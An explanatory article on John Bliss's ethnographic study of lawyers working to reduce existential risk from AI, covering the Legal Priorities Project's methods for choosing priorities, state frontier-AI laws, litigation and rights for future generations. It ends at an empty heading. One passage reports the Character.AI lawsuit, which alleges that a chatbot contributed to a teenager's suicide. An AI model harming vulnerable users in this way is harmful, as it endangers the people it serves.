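# John Bliss on lawyers, AI safety and the protection of future generations

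## Who is John Bliss, and what did he study?

John Bliss is a law professor at the University of Denver and a sociologist of the legal profession. His article *Existential Advocacy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics in 2024, presents what he describes as the first empirical study of lawyers who work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of a worthwhile future. These lawyers see advanced artificial intelligence as the leading source of that risk. Bliss calls them and the other legal advocates who work alongside them "existential advocates", though they do not use the name themselves and many are reluctant to accept any group label.

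Bliss earned a law degree at Berkeley in 2010 and a doctorate there in 2016, and his first research followed idealistic students through law school. His 2018 article *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* examines "public interest drift", in which students who arrive hoping to serve the public move towards jobs in law firms. According to his faculty profile at the University of Denver Sturm College of Law, his findings suggest that the first-year curriculum should do more to support such students, and he now co-directs a programme there to support them. He has also studied lawyers inside social movements, writing on the early fair housing campaign of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and on the first generation of animal rights lawyers. The subtitle of the NAACP article, "The Lost Scientific Model of the Early NAACP", suggests an interest that returns in his work on AI, where the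 advocates also try to reason like scientists.

Since 2021 Bliss has concentrated on AI. When Walters (2024), in *A Conversation with John Bliss*, asked him whether this was a pivot, he said it was, but that he was still asking how lawyers can do the most good and how their role limits what they can do. His newer work covers both chatbots in legal practice and teaching and the people who want to use law to contain AI's most serious dangers. According to his curriculum vitae on the University of Denver Sturm College of Law website, he served on the Colorado Senate's AI Impact Task Force in 2024 and 2025, and his book on the AI safety movement, *The Maybe?! Movement*, is due from Stanford University Press in 2027.

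### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The clearest example is human extinction, but the term also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose any prospect of a good future, such as a totalitarian order that nobody can ever overthrow or a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Unlike ordinary disasters, these outcomes are permanent. Bliss explains that humanity cannot learn from a first failure of this kind, so the usual method of regulating after an accident does not work.

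In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave his best guesses of the chance that each of these dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |
| Artificial intelligence that humans fail to align with their interests | 1 in 10 |
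| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks add up to one in six, so more familiar dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, add little to the total. Those two rank low because Ord was asking only about the permanent loss of humanity's future. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors to rebuild would not count. Ord also assumed that governments would recognize the problem and halve the risk. Without that assumption, the total would be about twice as high.

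Ord conceded that the figures were highly speculative, and researchers who offer similar ones warn that such estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, suggested a total below one per cent. The numbers also predate ChatGPT, and are best read as a record of the estimates available to the founders of this legal movement when they chose their cause.

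In judging how much a risk matters, many of the advocates draw on longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in what we do now. Derek Parfit, the philosopher behind much of this debate, compared an event that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Only the second rules out all later generations. Those generations could vastly outnumber the living, so anyone who gives even modest weight to their existence, and expects their lives to be worth living, will count extinction as a far greater loss than the deaths of the people alive at the time. "Strong" longtermism makes the far future the most important consideration in present decisions. When Bliss suggested a label for the advocates' outlook that implied the strong version, most of them expressed doubt about it. They also argued, without relying on any theory about unborn people, that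 an existential catastrophe would kill people who are alive today or ruin their lives, and that measures against it would help prevent smaller disasters too.

Most of these advocates came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates to find where money and work do the most good. The movement first focused mainly on global health and poverty, where members cited estimates that a few thousand dollars, well spent, would save a life. It later took up the suffering of animals, and then future generations. Members describe each step as widening the "moral circle", first across distance, then species, then time. Bliss calls the legal version of effective altruism's approach, in which lawyers choose causes and then tactics by expected impact, the "priorities methodology".

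### Two questions about lawyers who seek social change

Scholars of the legal profession have long debated social-change lawyering, meaning legal work done to advance a cause or movement beyond serving a single client. Bliss takes two questions from this debate, asking whether the existential advocates' work changes anything and to whom they are accountable.

The older literature on the first is largely critical. Stuart Scheingold wrote of a "myth of rights", and Gerald Rosenberg called the courts a "hollow hope". Both were attacking the belief that winning in court is enough to change how people live. Officials may ignore a judgment, and its opponents may organise more effectively than its supporters did. Faith in litigation also draws effort away from legislation and grassroots organising, and some scholars criticise the lawyers of the American civil rights movement for this.

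More recent research disputes that picture of lawyers as focused only on the courts. It points to integrated advocacy, which combines litigation with legislation, public opinion and organising. Scott Cummings, a leading scholar of this approach, uses the campaign for same-sex marriage as an example. Its lawyers ran local legislative campaigns to win over "hearts and minds" alongside their test cases. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, the judges could see public demand for a ruling that would once have looked very bold, and the shift in opinion had made the public readier to accept it. Bliss writes that the approach appears to improve results "in at least some contexts".

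*Serving Two Masters*, a 1976 article by Derrick Bell, is the classic statement of the question of whom lawyers answer to. Bell argued that in school desegregation cases, civil rights lawyers put their goal of racial integration ahead of the wishes of the Black families for whom they sued, many of whom cared more about the quality of their children's schools. Accountability in this sense covers both whom an advocate answers to and how those people can correct the advocate. Integrated advocacy partly remedies the problem, because a lawyer who works inside a movement hears from its members.

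That remedy is only partly open to the existential advocates. The families in Bell's account could object, hire someone else or speak to a newspaper. People who do not yet exist can do none of this, and they cannot form a grassroots movement for lawyers to join. As one of Bliss's interviewees put it, future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel." Bell's problem is therefore harder here, because the advocates may misjudge what their constituents want and no constituent can correct them.

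### The Legal Priorities Project

Bliss put these questions to the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a small organisation he described as the world's only legal organisation focused on existential risk. Christoph Winter led its founding team, which also included Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. Sources give different dates for its beginnings, mostly because they refer to different events. The idea came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, according to LPP's introductory announcement of August 2020. LPP's 2022 annual report dates its inception to late 2019, and Bliss writes that it was founded as a non-profit in 2020.

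The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) began as an academic venture. Its research agenda, published in January 2021, focused on AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. Bliss gave a talk in January 2023 and reviewed a write-up of it by the student group McGill EA x Law. According to the write-up, LPP first produced academic papers so that university courses could assign them and other researchers could cite them. In its second year, LPP turned to advising on policy. While Bliss was observing it, LPP also set up a litigation team with a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer. That team later shifted to guidance on proposed laws and regulations.

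The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) also changed its focus during the study. At first it concentrated on engineered pandemics, because its staff thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratories had a fair chance of success, while AI seemed important but hard to influence through law. As opportunities for AI legislation appeared, AI took priority over pandemics. In its annual report for 2022, LPP announced that AI would become more central to its research in the coming year. It was still small, with a core team equal to about six full-time staff and spending of about $1.1 million for the year, according to the report.

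The organisation then renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, most likely in the winter of 2023–24, though no source gives an exact date. The *Institute for Law and AI* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists a post of 28 November 2023 that still links to the old web address. On 7 February 2024 the organisation advertised a summer fellowship on the forum as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". Bliss's 2024 article uses the old name throughout.

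The organisation's focus and mission, as well as its name, have changed since Bliss's fieldwork. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes an institute that works only on AI, with one team for American law and policy, one for European Union law and one for longer-range legal ideas. Its stated mission is now to promote security, welfare and the rule of law, whereas in 2022 it was to mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations. Bliss's description fits the organisation as it was in 2021 and 2022, and may not fully apply to LawAI today.

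### The fieldwork and its limits

Bliss worked mainly as an ethnographer, joining a community, watching it at work and taking detailed notes on its habits and his own experience of belonging to it. He observed LPP for five months in 2021 and 2022 and sat in on 59 online meetings, ranging from weekly all-staff meetings to research workshops. LPP also let him read its online discussions and internal documents. He conducted 53 interviews, mostly by video, with full-time staff at eighteen organisations, and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops. He asked interviewees how they had come to the subject, what they thought of the community's culture and which legal strategies they favoured. The research took three years, although a 2022 draft abstract, titled *Existential advocacy*, had described a year-long study.

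Ethnographers of this kind build a theory from patterns in their notes rather than setting out to test a hypothesis. The method suits a question such as how a group argues its way to a decision, because the researcher can watch the discussion and compare what people say in interviews with what they do in meetings. It is much less suited to showing how common a view is. Bliss usually attributes opinions to "some" or "most" participants without giving a count. He also did not observe a comparable public interest organisation alongside LPP, and when he finds the advocates unusually open to dissent, he is comparing them with his own experience of academic life.

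Bliss says he went from outside observer to active participant in the field's discussions of strategy, and he kept attending LPP meetings after the formal observation had ended. He spent a year as a senior research fellow at LPP in 2022–23, and its annual report lists his article among the organisation's own academic papers. LawAI's *Prof John Bliss* page names him as a senior research affiliate, a role that his curriculum vitae dates from 2021. His university professorship paid for the study. He says he broadly agrees that existential risk matters and that this community is taking useful steps against it, and he acknowledges that his warm relations with its members probably influence some of his interpretations.

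Ethnographers often join the groups they study, and doing so probably gave Bliss access that a stranger would not have had. He argues that the advocates' habit of inviting criticism reduces the risk that he will flatter them. This is a weak safeguard, because their openness to criticism is itself one of his findings, and his sympathy could have led him to overstate it. His neutral descriptions of procedure, such as how a meeting weighed one project against another, are safer to rely on than his praise for the culture.

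Confidentiality also limits the article. Bliss gives details of particular advocacy projects only where participants allowed it, and he quotes nearly all of his interviewees anonymously. Readers therefore have little of the evidence they would need to check his claim that these advocates have taken "a leading role" in many recent legal and policy efforts on AI and future generations.

Bliss also did not try to measure whether the advocates had made anyone safer, and it is hard to see how he could have. One participant told him that cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe from fifteen to ten per cent would be a major win, but in almost every year a world with the lower risk would look the same as a world with the higher one.

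## How do these lawyers decide what to work on?

The advocates can almost never tell whether they have lowered the risk, so they put a great deal of effort into choosing what to work on. Bliss considers their way of choosing, the priorities methodology, new among public interest lawyers.

### Choosing a cause

Most lawyers who work for social change start with a cause. They may share an identity with the people it concerns, hold strong political convictions, or hear from a community that wants their help. The existential advocates try not to commit to a cause in advance, an approach effective altruists call "cause neutrality". Under this principle, a lawyer should consider any problem in the world and be ready to give up a favourite issue if work on another would do more good. When the Legal Priorities Project announced itself in 2020, it described its mission as legal research on "the world's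 most pressing problems", which "currently" led it to focus on future generations. *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, 2021), the project's research agenda, also named space governance and animal law as areas for further work.

In practice the founders started from a short list that other people had drawn up, rather than searching the whole world. They came out of an effective altruism group, and the two technologies on their first agenda, AI and synthetic biology, were the ones Ord had already rated most dangerous. They may well have checked his reasoning and agreed with it.

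To compare causes, the advocates also need some idea of what counts as doing good. Many talked to Bliss about maximising well-being, which is the aim of utilitarianism, but most were unsure how far to accept that theory. Some called themselves "2/3 utilitarian", a half-joking phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen. LPP's research agenda argues for protecting future generations mainly on utilitarian grounds, and adds arguments from duty and virtue for readers who reject those grounds.

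The advocates then judge each cause by its importance, neglect and tractability. Importance depends on how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglect counts in a cause's favour because the first few lawyers to take up a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. A cause is tractable if people can make progress on it without doing comparable harm elsewhere. A good choice has to do reasonably well on all three, which rules out enormous problems that nobody can influence and easy ones that thousands of people are already solving.

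LPP moved from engineered pandemics to AI once there were openings for AI legislation. Its staff had rated both dangers as important and neglected, so the order depended on tractability. LPP made such decisions through long discussions at what it called "theory of change retreats", and Bliss attended one that lasted three days.

The same openings should also have counted against working on AI to some extent, because legislators take up a subject when it has begun to attract attention and is therefore less neglected. Bliss does not describe how LPP weighed this against the greater tractability.

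The advocates say they would work on whatever the test favoured. One participant told Bliss that anybody who proved that AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". LPP's change of focus is some evidence of this, since it had already invested in work on pandemics. But pandemics and AI safety were both on the original list, and moving from one to the other is much easier than giving up on existential risk altogether.

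### Working backwards from the goal

Once they have a cause, the advocates plan in reverse. They write down the final goal, ask what would have to happen just before it, and repeat the question until they reach something that a person could do this week. The resulting map is known as a "theory of change", and the technique comes from philanthropy and impact investing. One chain in an internal LPP map that Bliss read runs roughly as follows, from the final goal down to the most immediate task:

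1. Humanity's long-term potential is safe.
2. Policymakers know about research on existential risk and value it.
3. LPP builds relationships with policymakers and encourages its affiliates to pursue careers in policy.
4. LPP builds relationships with organisations that already do policy outreach.

LPP conceded in its document that the final goal was "far too vague to guide our decision-making". That goal was meant to give every smaller task a reason. If the advocates change their minds about a goal near the top, they are supposed to reconsider everything below it, including work that is going well.

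Writing the chain down exposes assumptions that an organisation might otherwise never discuss. It also shows how much has to go right. If a plan depends on three steps and each has an even chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only one time in eight. The chain does not show what the actual chances are.

The procedure does not favour law over other approaches. For some years, effective altruists advised law students to take highly paid jobs and donate much of their income, and one participant described the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless". That advice has changed, and the community now sees much more value in legal work. Bliss suggests that the remaining doubts about law may be healthy, because they help the advocates avoid the faith in courts that scholars have criticised in earlier movements. For example, participants who hoped to establish legal rights for future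 generations kept in mind that governments might not enforce them.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The advocates try to estimate a project's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. They do this because a project can succeed without making any difference if somebody else would have done the same thing. An LPP report on litigation advised staff to compare each action with "feasible alternatives and counterfactuals", which always include doing nothing, and to consider the chance that the legislature or executive would deal with the issue "at some point anyway".

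Bliss watched LPP apply this reasoning when it was considering whether to submit formal comments on the United Nations Declaration on Future Generations. Many organisations that wanted to protect future generations would have commented as a matter of course, but LPP's staff debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the same hours. Bliss does not report what they decided. The debate also took time, and discussing a modest task at length can take as long as doing it.

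Participants sometimes made the stakes of a poor choice more vivid by describing them in terms of people alive today. They said the $5,000 that might be spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable illness.

### An illustrative calculation

Bliss describes LPP's debates but reports no calculation like the one below, which is an invented example. It follows the logic of the method and shows how much the result depends on guesswork.

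Take one participant's idea of a major win, a fall in the chance of an existential catastrophe from 15 to 10 per cent. Suppose that a project to promote a new law has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that fall. Its expected value is the size of the fall multiplied by the chance of causing it:

5 percentage points × 1/1,000 = 0.005 percentage points

Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that lawmakers would have passed the same law anyway. The project makes a difference only in the other 20 per cent of cases:

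0.005 percentage points × 0.2 = 0.001 percentage points

That is a reduction of only 1 in 100,000, but if the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly eight billion people, the project saves 80,000 lives on average. At $1 million, that is $12.50 per life, compared with the few thousand dollars that effective altruists quote for good health charities. Counting future generations makes the gap far wider. People who accept this reasoning can therefore devote their careers to projects that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

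The trouble is that nobody knows the inputs. The table keeps the five-point fall fixed and varies only the two other guesses.

| Chance that the project causes the fall | 20% chance that lawmakers act anyway | 80% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 points | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 points | 0.001 points | 0.0001 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 points | 0.0001 points | 0.00001 points |

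The largest figure is 4,000 times the smallest, and a reasonable person could defend either. The five-point fall and the starting risk of 15 per cent are also guesses. The project might even increase the risk, since a badly drafted law could push AI development into a country with weaker rules. If the project also had a 1 in 5,000 chance of raising the risk by five points, the expected harm of 0.001 percentage points would exactly cancel the expected benefit.

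The guesses matter less when the advocates compare similar projects. Two ways of promoting the same law would bring the same benefit if it passed, so LPP can rank them without estimating that benefit, by asking which is more likely to get the law passed for each hour of work. Lawyers have some evidence on that from earlier bills. Comparing AI with pandemics is much harder, because it requires separate estimates of each danger and of how far the law could reduce it. The other decisions depend on the choice of cause, and the method is least reliable for that choice.

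### Four norms that sustain the method

Because these inputs are so imprecise, an advocate could easily adjust the estimates to favour the project they already preferred. Bliss argues that four shared norms help prevent this.

Members treat uncertainty as normal and distrust confidence. One of them said that "anyone who comes across as overly certain will be greeted with suspicion". Bliss was struck by how often people who worked on existential risk discussed at length whether, or how much, it mattered.

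The advocates also prefer deliberate reasoning to strong emotion, since they worry that emotion draws people to whatever is familiar or close to them. They disagreed about how far to take this. Bliss observed a debate at LPP over whether to keep the word "rational" in the public description of its culture, because some members thought it implied that other people were irrational. Some also missed the emotion they had felt in other movements. A participant who had worked in animal welfare remembered that colleagues there would often "cry together" in meetings.

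"Supportive dissent" is Bliss's term for frequent criticism in a friendly setting. LPP's weekly staff meetings opened with a round of "achievements and gratitude", in which people talked about their health, their pets and the baking shows they liked. In the meetings he observed, participants often suggested a round of counterarguments. Some thought the warmth made it easier to hear an objection as help with an idea rather than as a personal attack. However, critics have argued that dissent in the wider community is less free than it looks.

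The last norm is a weak group identity. The advocates avoided group labels because they feared that loyalty to a group would create pressure to conform. "We unite around our epistemic norms," one said, meaning their standards for evidence and reasoning. Bliss rarely heard them look down on people with different priorities, although he had expected it of people who searched so hard for the right ones.

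These norms probably make it easier to admit a mistake, but they don't provide the missing evidence. A group that discusses its guesses openly and kindly may still agree on a wrong one.

### Is this better than the usual way of choosing?

The method addresses a weakness scholars had already noticed. According to Bliss, Deborah Rhode (2008) found in *Public Interest Law* that only 14 per cent of public interest law organisations used "extensive" formal processes to make decisions. Most relied on the judgement of experienced staff. A year later, in *Public Interest Litigation*, Scott Cummings and Rhode called for more systematic evaluation of what lawsuits achieve, and they too looked to philanthropy for ideas about directing legal work. Bliss writes that the existential advocates have followed such advice very directly, even to an extreme.

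More recent research suggests that informal choice is still common. In *Understanding the Litigation Priorities of Legal Impact Organizations*, Trowbridge used interviews and internal documents to study three American groups that bring cases on LGBTQ rights. He found that the preferences of individual lawyers influenced which issues the groups took to court more than funders did, although he had expected funders to have a strong influence. The lawyers also considered the community's needs and the chances of winning, but they followed no fixed formula. Trowbridge compares the process to theories of "organized chaos".

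Organisations that choose their work informally can still get good results. The groups in Trowbridge's study played a large part in the successful campaign for same-sex marriage. Their lawyers could also learn from events, because they could see how courts ruled and whether couples could marry. Neither his study nor Rhode's 14 per cent shows that organisations with formal procedures achieve more. The case for a formal method may be stronger in existential risk, where experience corrects bad judgement slowly, but the same lack of feedback makes it hard to show that the method works.

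The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) recognised the need to check its results. One internal report called for "specific measures of performance", and Bliss mentions a planned study of how judges might respond to legal arguments about existential risk, which could test one link in a theory of change. LPP's annual report for 2022 counted seven peer-reviewed papers from the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers. Such figures are easier to collect, but they show only that the team was productive, not that the papers reduced any risk.

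Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, doubted that lawyers were suited to this kind of reasoning. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he argued that the profession had failed to help prevent large-scale disasters, mainly because its training works against scientific thinking. A lawyer starts from the conclusion that suits the client and looks for ways to persuade others of it, rather than testing whether it is true as a scientist would. Posner wanted law schools to admit more students with scientific backgrounds and teach basic science to the rest, so that some graduates would understand why even an unlikely disaster can deserve legal attention.

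Bliss replies that the existential advocates are "living evidence of the exceptional case" that Posner hoped for. Most of them lack the scientific education he recommended and learned to reason about probabilities through effective altruism instead. This is a good answer to the claim that lawyers need a scientific education to reason this way, but a weaker one to Posner's complaint about legal training, because these lawyers learned to do so outside that training, and some told Bliss they had found little evidence-based reasoning in legal practice.

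The conflict that Posner described also arises when the advocates talk to officials. Several said that they play down uncertainty in these conversations. One explained that policymakers dislike the language of effective altruism and that "you need to speak a different dialect with them". An advocate can doubt a proposal in private and still argue for it firmly in public, as lawyers routinely do, but the officials deciding on it then hear less about those doubts than the advocate's colleagues do.

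Participants themselves complained that the method's constant doubt delays action. Discussions wandered or became too complicated, and plans changed too often. The McGill EA x Law write-up of Bliss's 2023 talk refers to a "culturally corrosive uncertainty" in work on unlikely but enormous events. One participant told Bliss that "one has to commit to a certain path at least for some time" and not change direction every few weeks. Commitment is especially important in legal work because a lawsuit or a bill can take years to produce a result.

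## What can lawyers do to reduce AI risk?

To reduce AI risk, the advocates Bliss studied advise on legislation, explore lawsuits, look for ways to give future generations legal rights, and train other lawyers. They treat all of this as one effort, in keeping with integrated advocacy. Bliss doesn't rank these kinds of work or recommend any particular law or lawsuit. Much has happened in each area since he finished his article in spring 2024.

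### Designing and drafting laws

When a government decides to regulate AI, lawyers help turn a general worry into rules that companies can follow and courts can enforce. They help decide which companies the law covers, what those companies must do, who checks that they comply, and what happens if they don't. According to Bliss, the existential advocates have advised national governments and international organisations on these questions.

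Bliss lists the main proposals without choosing between them. Licensing would require a company to get permission before it builds or releases a powerful system. Safety tests and outside audits would check the system itself for dangers. Liability would make the company pay for harm afterwards, and compulsory insurance would help ensure it could pay. Liability works badly against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Bliss cites, suggests awarding extra damages in smaller cases where the company also risked a much larger disaster, so that it pays for that risk while people can still sue.

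Several American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general AI systems. California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction and much easier for an official to apply. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law creates no new liability for harm and relies on transparency and risk management.

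New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists differences between the two laws that show the kinds of choices drafters make.

| Choice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
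| Keeping the law up to date | Officials recommend new definitions to the legislature | Regulators can write rules themselves |
| Further provisions | Protection for employees who report dangers | A register of frontier developers |

A three-day deadline gives officials a better chance of acting while an incident is still going on, but the developer will know less about what happened. Letting regulators write rules makes it easier to keep up with a technology that changes within months.

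Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law also requires independent audits of large developers, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Outside auditing is one of the proposals on Bliss's list.

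*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely, in September 2024. Judged by the advocates' own test of what would have happened otherwise, the modest laws may achieve only a little, since many developers already did much of what they require. But they do make it harder for a company to drop a safety practice when it becomes expensive. It is unclear how much the lawyers Bliss studied contributed to these laws.

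Participants told Bliss that even getting politicians to pay attention was hard. One thought that "99.5% of policymakers" did not seriously believe humanity could go extinct in the next hundred years. Another said that people in politics work on a "24-hour review cycle" and regard a year as the long term. Lawmakers also asked how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". In a talk summarised by McGill EA x Law, Bliss advised raising a familiar issue first to win leaders' support, and warned that this work involves substantial compromise.

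Bliss cites President Biden's executive order on AI as progress, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Bliss also describes the European Union's AI Act loosely, writing that it bans high-risk AI systems and limits training runs above 10^25 floating point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). The Act bans only a short list of uses and regulates high-risk systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", so the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size.

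### Bliss on Colorado's AI task force

Bliss has taken part in this kind of work, although on a law about discrimination rather than existential risk. In May 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI, which covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and a task force then considered how to improve it. The 26 members listed in the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) include Bliss, legislators and other law professors. The group met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from companies such as Google and Microsoft and from civil liberties and consumer groups.

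The task force's report, published in February 2025, sorted the proposed changes by how close the two sides were to agreement. They agreed on a handful of minor revisions. They also agreed that the law should define "consequential decisions" more clearly, but not on how to define them. The task force made no substantive recommendation on the hardest questions, including whether companies should keep a legal duty of care and whether businesses with fewer than 50 employees should remain exempt from some requirements. It mainly advised lawmakers and interested groups to keep talking. The report does not record individual members' views, so none of its conclusions can be attributed to Bliss.

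Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had chaired the task force, told CBS News (2026) that the original law "was pretty aggressive".

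The old law required companies to take steps against discrimination by AI systems. The new one focuses on telling people when an automated tool has materially influenced an important decision about them, and on giving them rights in response. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October 2026.

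A lawyer on such a body can help find wording that both sides accept, but in Colorado the most important disputes were about how much to ask of companies, and better wording could not settle them.

### Going to court

Bliss says lawyers might, for example, sue an AI lab to stop the release of a risky product. Some advocates have also consulted lawyers who are exploring whether imposing an existential risk on people could be a civil wrong, a breach of human rights or a crime.

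A lawsuit brought before any harm occurs asks the court to order the defendant to stop. In American federal courts, the person suing must usually show that they face a concrete, imminent injury of their own and that the court can do something about it. Existential risk fits these requirements badly because everybody shares it and nobody can say when the harm would occur. Bliss cites a similar problem in climate law. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government over its support for fossil fuels, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that judges had no power to give them an effective remedy. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

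Participants worried about judges too. Courts rely on earlier decisions, and there are none about human extinction. Most judges also lack training in quantitative subjects, and legal standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" do not specify a probability. A judge who normally asks whether something is more likely than not may struggle with a one per cent chance that everybody dies. Other participants were more hopeful and thought courts might see future generations as a minority left out of elections, and that judges' habit of working with abstract principles might help them extend human rights across time.

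Suing is easier after somebody has been hurt. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was to blame. Cases like this can give companies a reason to test products more carefully, but they deal with harms that have already happened to particular people.

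A lawsuit may be useful even if it fails. Internal LPP documents described four indirect benefits:

- It can teach the public that a problem is urgent.
- It can encourage supporters and help a movement grow.
- It can make an unfamiliar idea seem legitimate.
- It can attract money and strengthen the advocates' position in negotiations.

These benefits are plausible, but losing a lawsuit can set a bad precedent, discourage supporters and make the idea look foolish. A lawsuit also needs a client, and a client who wants compensation soon may have little interest in a long fight over the future of humanity. LPP's staff knew about this conflict and wanted to avoid overriding their clients' interests, as some civil rights lawyers had done.

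Companies can use the courts too. Colorado replaced its AI law less than three weeks after the order in xAI's case. The lawsuit added pressure to act, but legislators had already wanted to rewrite the law for two years.

### Legal rights for future generations

Some advocates want the law to protect future people directly. Courts or legislatures could recognise a right to life for them, or give them standing (the right to have a case heard) through a representative alive today. Bliss sees some promise in this, citing research by LPP's Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler that found references to future generations in 81 national constitutions. He also notes that some courts have begun to enforce such provisions in climate cases.

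His most striking example is a 2021 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, which he says struck down a national climate law and cited a "special duty of care" for the benefit of future generations. The ruling was narrower than this suggests. The court objected to part of the law because it set no adequate path for cutting emissions after 2030, and parliament responded that year with stricter targets. The successful claimants were living people, many of them young, and the court reasoned that they would later face drastic limits on their freedom if Germany used up most of its remaining carbon allowance now. It also said that people not yet born do not currently hold fundamental rights.

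The same argument would be difficult to make about AI. The German judges had an estimate of how much carbon the country could still emit, so they could see how delay would shift the burden. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much AI development is safe. Climate rulings can also be reversed. Bliss cites a 2021 Dutch judgment that ordered Shell to cut its emissions, but an appeals court overturned it in November 2024.

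Bliss was looking ahead to a United Nations declaration on future generations, which LPP had debated commenting on. Member states adopted the declaration in September 2024, but it is not legally binding.

The advocates knew that enforcement might be weak. One said countries had not respected international health regulations during Covid, even though that participant considered them the most advanced rules in the international system. Another still saw value in agreements without strong enforcement, because they can "inform the common language that people use" and influence whether officials consider extreme risks. If so, the UN declaration may be more useful to advocates for starting conversations with governments than for winning cases against them.

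### Training lawyers and informing officials

All of this work needs more lawyers who understand the subject if it is to grow. LPP ran summer fellowships and speaker programmes, and the advocates held workshops to teach policymakers about unlikely but enormous dangers. LPP's academic papers also led some universities to offer courses on longtermist topics, according to McGill EA x Law.

Bliss's most detailed example comes from Nairobi, where a Kenyan member of LPP led an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students. Some of them first thought longtermism "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much poverty, hunger and corruption. In a survey at the end, the fellows rated people in the far future as the group deserving the greatest concern. The fellowship's leader ran the survey himself, though, so the students may have known what he hoped to hear. He also told Bliss that several fellows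 went on to positions focused on existential risk. These career choices are better evidence of a lasting effect, though some of the fellows might have taken this path anyway.

LPP is no longer the only organization in the field. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, co-directs the Center for Law and AI Risk and advises the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, according to Filan (2025, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*).

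Michele Neitz, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, writes on the Future of Life Institute's *Michele Neitz* page that many lawyers have little sense of AI's large-scale dangers because the profession has concentrated on using AI for research and writing. Since many government officials are lawyers, she worries that policymakers share this blind spot. Bliss teaches about both AI's dangers and its use in legal work. His courses include one on AI and the future of the legal profession, and he told Walters about a new non-profit he was helping to develop that teaches lawyers about generative AI. Such training does not necessarily cover catastrophic risk, but it reaches many people who would never apply for a fellowship on human extinction.

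Lawyers could also help the researchers who test AI models. A result that convinces an engineer may not satisfy a court or regulator, and lawyers have long experience of judging what counts as proof and finding weaknesses in the other side's evidence.

### Governing AI companies

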